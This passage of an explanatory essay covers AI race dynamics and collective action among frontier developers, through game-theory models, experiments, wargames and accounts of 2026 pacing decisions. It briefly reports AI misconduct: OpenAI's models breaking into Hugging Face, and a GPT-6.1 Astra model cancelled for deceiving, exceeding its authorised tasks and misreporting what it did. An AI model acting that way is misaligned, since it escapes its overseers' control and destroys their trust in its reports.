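An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the €0.05 return. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, one more chip within that range reduces the risk of falling short by 1/*w*. This saves the buyer €15/*w* on average, so the chip is worth buying if

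15/*w* > 0.95

or if *w* is below about 15.8. In a wider range each player would rather leave the purchase to someone else, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The results changed sharply at about this point:

| Threshold | Average loss an expensive chip saves its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 if it completes the total, otherwise nothing | 8 of 10 | 98% |
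| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 version, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. With the next two wider ranges, every group suffered the loss. With the widest range, one group bought enough chips to reduce its risk by 7 per cent, and the other nine did not reduce theirs at all.

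Uncertainty about the threshold undoes the effect of fear because it makes each contribution less likely to be decisive. When the threshold is exactly 150 and the group has 149 chips, the last chip saves its buyer €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the same chip reduces the risk by only one percentage point. The expected saving is €1.50 across the ten players, so the group should still buy the chip, but the buyer gets only €0.15 of this. The incentives are then the same as in the earlier illustration with five developers, where each extra dollar of safety work slightly reduced a shared risk.

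Uncertainty about the size of the loss should matter much less. If players think they are equally likely to lose €10 or €20, the expected loss is still €15 and the calculation is unchanged. A larger expected loss can also compensate for a wider range. With a range of 100 chips, buying would be worthwhile if each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15. Some AI disasters could be bad enough to meet such a condition, but a developer would have to believe both that the loss would be that large and that its own precautions would noticeably reduce the risk.

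AI developers know much less about the threshold than any of these players did. Nobody knows how many months of testing would make a model safe, or how far capabilities can grow before existing methods of control fail. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* compares players who know the odds of each possible threshold with players who don't. Every group succeeded when it knew the exact threshold. Groups generally did worse when the threshold was uncertain, and worst when they did not know the odds either.

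Better information can help if it arrives in time and is precise enough. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, adapted the game of Milinski and colleagues. Some groups initially knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, one set of groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and another that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning increased cooperation, and it did not reliably prevent the loss.

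An AI accident would be a poor warning of this kind. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models showed that existing precautions were too weak, but not how much stronger they needed to be. Intermediate targets may be more useful. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a target for the middle of the game modestly improved groups' chances of reaching the final target. Developers could likewise agree on a safety test that a model must pass before they train the next one, without having to agree on what would ultimately make AI safe.

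### A model of AI researchers

The same structure appears in a model of whether AI researchers will follow voluntary ethical guidelines. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, divide a population of researchers into groups of size *N*. Each researcher starts with an endowment *b* and either cooperates, at a cost of a fraction *c* of the endowment, or defects. A group succeeds if the share of cooperators reaches a critical level, *p**. If it fails, then with perceived probability *r* every member loses a fraction *m* of the endowment. The average loss from failure is therefore *rm*, and the payoffs are:

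| | Group succeeds | Group fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | *b*(1 − *c*) | *b*(1 − *c* − *rm*) |
| **Defector** | *b* | *b*(1 − *rm*) |

Within each column the defector does better by *bc*. Cooperating can pay only when it moves the group from the right-hand column to the left. A decisive researcher gets *b*(1 − *c*) by cooperating and *b*(1 − *rm*) by defecting, and so gains only if

*rm* > *c*

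In the game run by Milinski and colleagues, an equal share cost half the endowment and failure put everything at risk, so *c* was 0.5 and *rm* was 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. Many groups succeeded only when *rm* was 0.9, which was also the only case in which contributing was clearly worthwhile for a decisive player.

Researchers rarely know whether they will be decisive. If the chance of being decisive is *q*, they gain on average by cooperating when *q* × *rm* is greater than *c*. The last two columns show the average gain from cooperating, as a share of the endowment, when cooperating costs a tenth of the endowment, half of the group must cooperate, and each of the other members cooperates with probability one half.

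| Group size *N* | Chance of being decisive | Gain if *rm* = 0.4 | Gain if *rm* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| 4 | 38% | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| 20 | 18% | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| 100 | 8% | −0.07 | −0.04 |

Doubling the perceived risk makes cooperation worthwhile in a group of 20 but not in a group of 100.

LaCroix and Mohseni simulate 100 researchers who, instead of making such calculations, tend to copy those who are doing better and occasionally change strategy at random. Cooperation spreads more easily when groups are small, the cost is low and the perceived danger is high. A low *p** generally helps too, as long as it is above zero. Only the product *rm* matters, so a likely but minor loss can have the same effect as an unlikely but severe one.

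Based on these results, LaCroix and Mohseni recommend voluntary agreements among small groups, such as individual laboratories, with a few modest commitments instead of a long list. They also suggest teaching more people about AI risks and think that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it.

The advice on small groups suits guidelines whose benefits stay within a laboratory, but it is less useful for preventing a worldwide disaster. In the model, a group that succeeds is safe whatever happens to the others, but a laboratory that keeps its promises would still be exposed to an AI built elsewhere, even if the industry were split into small groups. It helps that there are already few frontier developers, but all of them must cooperate to provide a weakest-link good. With four developers and *rm* = 0.4, each should cooperate only if it thinks each of the other three is at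 least 63 per cent likely to do so. If *rm* rises to 0.8, this threshold falls to 50 per cent.

Overstating the danger is also risky, since warnings about AI's power can tempt a government to build it first. The model leaves out this response because defectors in it gain nothing at a rival's expense.

### Adding a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, included that temptation. They recruited people online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two companies split them if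 they were level.

A company that won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose all its earnings. The risk rose with the share of its choices that had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

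The rules help explain why the higher risk had so little effect. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two companies that always choose safety tie and earn 59 points each. If one makes a single unsafe choice, it wins outright. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, one unsafe choice out of nine brings only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, so the company can expect about 99 points. The other company then has a strong reason to take a risk as well.

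The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the rival had just made one. Among participants who had just chosen safety and were level with their rival, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both had just been safe, participants who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but this difference was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they present them as associations, not proof of cause.

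The risk in this experiment was also private. A reckless company endangered only its own winnings, so the results provide little evidence about fear of a shared disaster. But they do show that people may respond more to a competitor's behaviour than to a large change in the danger. RAND's two-country game similarly predicts that the size of the catastrophe stops affecting a country's choice once its rival is racing.

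### People playing developers and governments

Strategy exercises are less controlled but closer to the real situation. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams usually play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams negotiate, choose up to two policy actions and divide their research effort among projects, some of which they can keep secret. Each team has its own conditions for victory, but all the teams can lose together. A team that builds an AI capable of transforming society usually rolls dice to decide whether the system is safe.

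*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 included people working or training to work in AI development or governance, and staff of AI companies played in four.

In the game, companies usually raced each other. They stressed the importance of safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments tended to react late and to back their own country's companies. Several teams often finished a powerful AI in the same turn. Safety was then a weakest-link good, because the game ended badly for everyone if any of these systems was unsafe.

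Many games ended in hurried negotiations between the two states. These usually failed to produce terms acceptable to both sides, and when they succeeded, someone often broke the agreement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a team playing Microsoft that signs a treaty to halt advanced research until safety work is complete, then continues the research in secret. Good outcomes almost always required coordination, and were most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on thorough verification.

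Five of the games were played at effective altruism conferences, and members of that movement are generally very concerned about AI risk. Many players were therefore aware of the danger, yet they still usually raced. This evidence is only suggestive, because a worried player may have been playing an official who was not worried.

The exercises were also not experiments, because nobody varied the level of danger while keeping everything else the same. The three people who reported the patterns had helped to design the game, ran it, and decided what happened when players took unusual actions. They had built in the assumption that companies would outpace governments that did not act early, so the finding that governments fell behind is partly a result of the design. They filled in the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The exercises are better evidence of how an agreement could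 fail than of how often agreements would fail.

### What staff, officials and the public say

Concern about AI is easier to measure than willingness to make sacrifices that rivals do not. For example, the American poll on superintelligence mentioned earlier does not show whether the people who wanted nobody to develop it yet would want their own country to wait if China continued.

The employees who signed the statement on pacing the frontier came closer to addressing the problem by asking for conditions under which their companies could slow down together. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. They gave up far less by signing than their employers would by delaying, so the statement is good evidence of concern but weaker evidence of what companies would sacrifice.

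Officials have also taken the easier steps first. Roussel and colleagues report that by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. They see this as a sign that concern has become mainstream, but warn that greater concern among researchers and the public may not change policy. Similarly, many of Barrett and Dannenberg's players bought their ten cheap chips whatever the others might do, but when the threshold was very uncertain, only two of the 100 players bought all twenty of their chips. Founding an institute is more like buying a cheap chip than an expensive one, which would be closer to holding back a finished model.

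### From the laboratory to frontier developers

The experiments support only the claim that people facing a shared loss contribute more when they think the loss is likely, especially if they know how much is enough to prevent it. Frontier developers don't know how much is enough, and they also have unequal stakes and could gain by being first.

A prize for being first would matter most when the danger is moderate. Suppose that in the game of Milinski and colleagues, an extra prize goes to a player who contributes less than everyone else, and a disaster would destroy the prize too. If the other five players each pay €20 and the risk of disaster is 90 per cent, the sixth would need a prize of more than €160 to gain by paying nothing. If the risk is 50 per cent, any prize would be enough. A danger that developers consider very likely can therefore deter them from racing even for a large prize,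 but one they consider no more than 50 per cent likely would deter them much less.

Inequality makes it harder to agree on who should pay. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90 per cent version with players who started with €20 to €60, and found that they did not share the effort fairly. In another experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, the software made three poor players contribute the maximum for three rounds while three rich players paid nothing. Once the players could choose, the rich still gave much less. Groups did far better when players could announce how much they intended to give, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor believed them.

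Other differences favour the developers. The students were anonymous strangers who played for about an hour, while the heads of AI companies know each other and can adjust their plans for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that see each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Among the equilibria the paper mainly studies, only racing is possible when the danger is low, and both racing and pacing are possible when it is intermediate. When the danger is high enough, pacing remains an equilibrium but constant racing does not. The laboratory games suggest that companies facing intermediate danger could easily end up racing, since even students who would clearly have gained by cooperating often failed to do so.

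Communication would help developers, but probably not all equally. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that groups did better when players could share their feelings and expectations. Players who were already inclined to help kept contributing even when the group had fallen behind, while committed free-riders did not change their behaviour. If the outcome depends on total effort, willing contributors might be able to make up the difference. If every developer must hold back a dangerous model, a single unpersuaded developer is enough to cause failure.

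## Restraint by one developer acting alone

A developer that fears an AI disaster can act without waiting for its rivals to agree with it. It can test for longer, publish its methods or hold back a finished model. How much this achieves depends largely on whether its rivals follow its example or take advantage of it.

### When others match an effort and when they offset it

Two developers' efforts are substitutes if more effort from one makes the other want to do less, and complements if it makes the other want to do more.

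For an example of substitutes, suppose that the earlier illustration of safety spending had only two developers, A and B, who would still stop spending once their combined total reached $4.6 billion. If they spend $2.3 billion each and A then raises its share to $3.3 billion, B will cut its own to $1.3 billion. The total is unchanged, so the risk is still 1 per cent.

Efforts are complements when safety depends on the weakest link. Suppose both developers start at 2 units of effort, with the same payoffs as before (3 for each unit of safety, minus 2 for each unit of effort). If A raises its effort to 5 and B stays at 2, A loses 6. But B gains 1 for every unit it adds until it matches A, so it has a reason to go up to 5 as well. Each developer is then 3 better off than at the start.

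If A adds one unit of effort and B responds by changing its own effort by *r*, their combined effort changes by 1 + *r*. In the first example *r* is −1, and in the second it is +1. Safety research, which others can copy, is often a substitute, while applying safety methods is more often a complement.

The temptation to be first also affects how others respond to one developer's restraint. In RAND's two-country game, a country does better to match its rival's restraint if the shared danger is large enough. Otherwise it does better to keep racing, because the rival's restraint makes the race easier to win.

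### The race to the top

Amodei founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company can make the whole industry more careful without any agreement. He calls this a "race to the top" and explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) how it should work. The theory implies a positive *r*.

Anthropic develops methods for shaping its models' behaviour and preventing misuse, then publishes them so that other companies can adopt them. This saves rivals the cost of discovering a method, but they still have to pay to implement it and may lose time doing so.

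Competition for staff gives developers a reason to accept the disadvantages of restraint. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence.

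Anthropic also publishes detailed analyses of the risks from its models. These should help the public and governments oversee AI companies, including those that publish less. Amodei compares the combined effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He thinks it is easy to underestimate because nobody directs it.

The claim about recruitment is plausible, but the evidence is Amodei's own account. Some support comes from OpenAI, which lost several senior safety staff in 2026. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the head of an AI safety nonprofit argued that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused some of its work that August. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the recruitment effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Other companies might then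 overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

Amodei says that the race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, but he admits to "a real tension". A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but it also speeds up the whole field. Rivals may copy its safety practices while working faster to catch up with its models. Amodei thinks that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly, but that its record supports the strategy.

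He also concedes that a company can push others to improve without being in the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz treats this as a reason not to lead. He thinks Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety, and that its safety standards are too low to justify its speed. The disagreement depends partly on how much more influence a leader has than a close second, which nobody has measured. If the difference is small, Anthropic could get most of the benefit while doing less to accelerate its rivals.

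### The three-step plan

By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that setting an example was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned AI agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

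Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can teach them a great deal. He now believes that even an extra year or two of work on alignment, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators access similar to that of its own employees.
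2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other is complying.

Only the first step, embedding evaluators, needs no one else's agreement, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. Embedded evaluators make it possible to check whether a developer is keeping a promise to slow down, but they don't slow anything down by themselves, so most of the extra year or two would have to come from the other steps.

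### What developers gave up on their own

OpenAI had already paused some training after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and the company used it partly to isolate its testing environments. The pause and further safety work delayed the release of its Astra model by several weeks.

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, describes these as tests of whether the model stayed within its authorised tasks and accurately reported what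 it had done. OpenAI gave up the launch's revenue and attention, but only until it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he also said the company would wait longer if necessary.

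Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

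It is hard to tell whether either company was following the other. Anthropic did not match OpenAI's pause in August, but its delay three months later may have been a response to OpenAI's decisions. Both companies may also have been reacting to the same incidents and pressures, as may have been the case with embedded evaluators.

### How much time the delays bought

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would risk about half its lead.

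The benefit to everyone else looks much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the delay. In the group's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or roughly one day for every two or three weeks of delay. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

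The estimate is low partly because Anthropic is delaying only one training run, and other companies are not delaying at all. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and the later run will benefit. This also suggests that Anthropic is giving up less than six weeks of its lead.

Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect than a delay to one run. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but a larger effect makes sense because the wait applies to every new frontier model, not just one, and slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development.

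A delay can also bring benefits other than time. Security improvements made during a delay could stop a thief from taking the next model, even if the delay lasts only days. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued after the August pause that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however many weeks that takes. Pausing releases also keeps new models away from people who would misuse them, but it does less to reduce the danger of losing control of a model inside the company.

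Outsiders cannot easily confirm that Anthropic gave up anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. That risk of exposure offers some protection against an outright lie, but less against presenting an already planned gap in pretraining as a sacrifice.

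### Anthropic's policy when competitors do not follow

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions specified the precautions that each level of capability required. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those precautions in place in time, whatever its competitors were doing.

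Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. An employee who had pushed for the change wrote in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise its commitments if other developers made no similar ones. But the employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

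Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. An appendix lists three situations in which Anthropic makes promises that depend on its competitors. The last row of the table below shows the case the list omits.

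| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay its AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor is close | To make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make a strong case of this kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
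| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead and has weak safety measures | Nothing specific | It would "strongly consider" a pause |

A model is "highly capable" here if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

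These are mostly promises to treat safety as a complement. If every developer adopted them, a careful industry would tend to stay careful. But close rivals with weak precautions could also stay as they were, because none would have promised to strengthen its precautions first. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

Its argument for the change is stronger for some dangers than for others. Suppose that two developers each have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their AI, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent. If one developer stops and the other carries on as before, it falls to 10 per cent. A pause by one developer does much less to prevent misuse, because that risk depends on whichever developer has the weakest safeguards. A pause could even make matters worse if the remaining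 developer became more careless, or if the one that stopped had been producing safety methods that both used.

The November 2026 delay seems to have gone further than the policy required. Rivals were a few months away, so Anthropic could hardly claim that no competitor was close, and Amodei presented the decision as voluntary. A developer can therefore show restraint even if its written policy makes allowances for careless rivals, but such a policy gives those rivals little assurance that the restraint will continue.

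### Handing the lead to the less careful

Anthropic's reason for not promising to stop alone is also the most common objection to any unilateral restraint. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave the example of a developer that thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if the developer wins the race and a 60 per cent chance if someone else does. Stopping would then seem to lower the chance of a good outcome.

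On the same numbers, a short delay is much easier to justify. With an even chance of winning, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70 per cent, and stopping altogether reduces it to 60. Suppose that a delay cuts the developer's chance of winning to 40 per cent. The delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the developer's own AI turns out well from 80 to more than 85 per cent. It is also worthwhile if the developer's AI becomes no safer but the developer's example raises the rival's chance from 60 to more than about 63 per cent. A modest race to the top could therefore justify a delay, but not a permanent stop.

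The gap between 80 and 60 may also reflect a developer's overconfidence in its own care, like Tan's "saviour premium". If the true figures were equal, stopping would not reduce the chance of a good outcome, and even a small improvement in safety would justify a delay.

Amodei sees authoritarian states as the least careful competitors. He rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his warning that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay fits within it, but the extra year or two he hopes for may not.

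Lifland instead concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. The pause would then work as a signal even before it made AI much safer. China might use the pause to catch up, so Lifland's plan includes a point at which the United States would resume research.

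### Sacks's dare and the suspicion of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied to Amodei's first essay the day it appeared. He wrote that if Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow down, they should do so without waiting for the government, since they were the frontier. If they did not, he said, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry to shape the rules for its own benefit.

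*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks opposed rewarding a slowdown with any exemption from antitrust law, which he said would let the companies "form a cartel", or with any approval process that replaced product liability. In his view, liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

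Sacks has a point about sincerity, since a company risks little by calling for a slowdown but can lose a lot by delaying a model. But his dare ignores the difference between acting alone and acting together. He wrote that the two companies should simply agree not to build superintelligence, yet antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Without an agreement, each would have to trust the other to stop, and neither could commit Google DeepMind or Chinese developers to doing the same. Liability does not solve this problem either, because there is a limit to what a company can pay. Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation to it.

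Anthropic's later delay did not persuade the company's best-known critic, Sacks. In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reported that he had called Amodei's new proposals regulatory capture as well. Costly restraint may still persuade observers who are undecided about a company's motives.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that already does extensive testing would gain if the law forced its competitors to do the same. But Amodei wants any federal law to let states impose stricter rules in most areas, and he does not want compliance with it to shield companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted only protection from competition would have little reason to ask for either. A rule can also benefit Anthropic and still make the public safer, so its effects matter more than its proposers' motives.

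### Whether companies should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Karpf argues that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race at the time, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He thinks outside monitoring fails unless the government enforces it. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Sam Altman did postpone OpenAI's sale, saying the company had too much safety work to do.

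OpenAI's cancelled release raises the same problem even for people who approve of the decision. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether the public is exposed to a dangerous product. A company under greater financial pressure, or with less worrying test results, might have decided differently.

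This is a good argument against relying on voluntary restraint, but a poor one against practising it. Governments cannot yet judge such models, so a developer that waited for government instructions before holding one back would have released GPT-6.1 Astra. In his second essay, Amodei also partly answers Karpf's objection by calling for laws that would let the government block the training or release of a model, including one of Anthropic's.

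## Conditional agreements, verification and penalties

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. It risks much less by making a conditional commitment, a promise to slow down that binds only if enough rivals make the same promise. Whether developers keep the promise depends on what each could gain by breaking it and how soon the others would notice.

### "I will if you will"

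In the earlier coordination game, a careful developer gets 4 if the other is careful too and 0 if the other races, while racing brings 3 either way. A developer should therefore be careful only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the other will be. Now suppose that each can sign a promise to be careful that takes effect only if the other signs too. If both sign, each gets 4. If only one signs, its promise lapses and it can race and get 3. A developer loses nothing by signing, because it no longer risks getting 0. Neither has a reason to break the promise later, because racing against a careful rival brings 3 instead of 4.

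The same promise is much weaker in RAND's two-country game with a shared cost of 10. Each country gets 60 if both are careful, but a country that races while the other stays careful gets 66 and leaves the other with 34. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both might sign and then cheat. The promise holds only if each side would notice cheating and respond before the cheater gained from it.

An assurance contract removes the temptation by making the promise enforceable. People pledge money for a public good, and an organiser collects it only if the pledges reach a set total. Crowdfunding websites such as Kickstarter use this rule. In the earlier safety project, which costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two developers, a contract that needs both signatures gives these payoffs:

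| | B signs | B does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 25, 25 | 0, 0 |
| **A does not sign** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Neither developer can now get 100 by letting the other pay, because the project goes ahead only if both pay. However, a developer that expects the other not to sign gains nothing by signing, so both might decline to sign.

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the dominant assurance contract. The organiser promises a bonus to anyone who signed if the contract fails for lack of signatures. With a bonus of 5, the payoffs become:

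| | B signs | B does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 25, 25 | 5, 0 |
| **A does not sign** | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B signs, A gets 25 by signing instead of 0, and if B does not, A still gets 5 instead of 0. Both developers therefore sign, and the organiser never has to pay the bonus. It could also charge each developer a fee of less than 25.

With more participants, the organiser must decide how many signatures are enough. Suppose that five developers each value the project at 100. If all five must sign, each pays 30 and gains 70, and a developer that refuses also loses the project. If three signatures are enough, each signer pays 50 and gains 50, while the two that stay out gain 100, so each developer would prefer to stay out and let three others sign. Requiring every signature prevents free-riding, but it also lets a single developer block the agreement.

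An organiser can collect money in advance, but a developer that agrees to slow down must keep doing so for months and could secretly speed up at any time. Tabarrok's bonus might persuade developers to sign an agreement on pacing, but something else would have to make them keep it.

### Cooperation over many rounds

One possibility is the threat of a renewed race. Abraham and colleagues study this by extending their game to many rounds. In each round, both countries choose whether to be careful or race. With probability *p*, AGI does not arrive, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress and play another round. Otherwise, AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the original game, and the game ends.

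Suppose *A* = 100, *B* = 20, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 10, as before. The interim return is *C* = 5 to each country if both are careful, *D* = 4 to each if both race, and *F* = 6 to a country that races alone. Without any threat, racing against a careful country is always better, since it brings 66 instead of 60 if AGI arrives and 6 instead of 5 if it does not.

Now suppose that both countries follow a "grim trigger" strategy. They are careful until one of them races, and from the next round both race for good. Before AGI arrives, they can expect *p*/(1 − *p*) rounds of interim returns on average, so a country that stays careful expects

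60 + 5*p*/(1 − *p*)

A country that races now gets 66 if AGI arrives at once. If not, it gets 6 for this round, and both then race until the end, which is worth 50 + 4*p*/(1 − *p*). It therefore expects

66(1 − *p*) + *p*(6 + 50 + 4*p*/(1 − *p*))

The two are equal when 14*p*² − 21*p* + 6 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.38. Cooperation holds if *p* is higher than this. The threat is believable because a country does better by racing once its rival is racing.

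Abraham and colleagues assume that each country sees what the other did in the previous round. The last column of the table drops this assumption and gives the longest time racing could go unnoticed without becoming worthwhile.

| Chance *p* that AGI does not arrive in a round | Average rounds until AGI | Value of staying careful | Value of racing if noticed after one round | Longest delay that cooperation survives |
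|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 61.3 | 64.2 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 65.0 | 63.0 | 1 round |
| 0.8 | 5 | 80.0 | 70.8 | 3 rounds |
| 0.9 | 10 | 105.0 | 89.4 | 7 rounds |

If each round lasts a month and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given month, countries will keep cooperating as long as each would discover cheating within seven months. If discovery took longer, a cheating country would have so many chances to reach AGI first that the punishment would no longer outweigh the benefit of cheating.

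Cooperation weakens as AGI gets closer because a country that cheats may gain the prize at once, while its punishment would last only a few rounds. If both countries know which round will be the last, cooperation never starts. Neither can punish the other for cheating in the last round, so both race in it. Since they will race in that round whatever happens in the one before, they have no reason to be careful in the earlier one either, and the same reasoning applies to every round before that.

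This is a serious problem for pacing, because developers most want to slow down when AI is about to automate research, which is when the threat of a renewed race is least effective. Greater fear can make up for this. If *c* is 25 instead of 10, cooperation holds for any value of *p*, because even in the last round a country has no reason to race against a careful rival.

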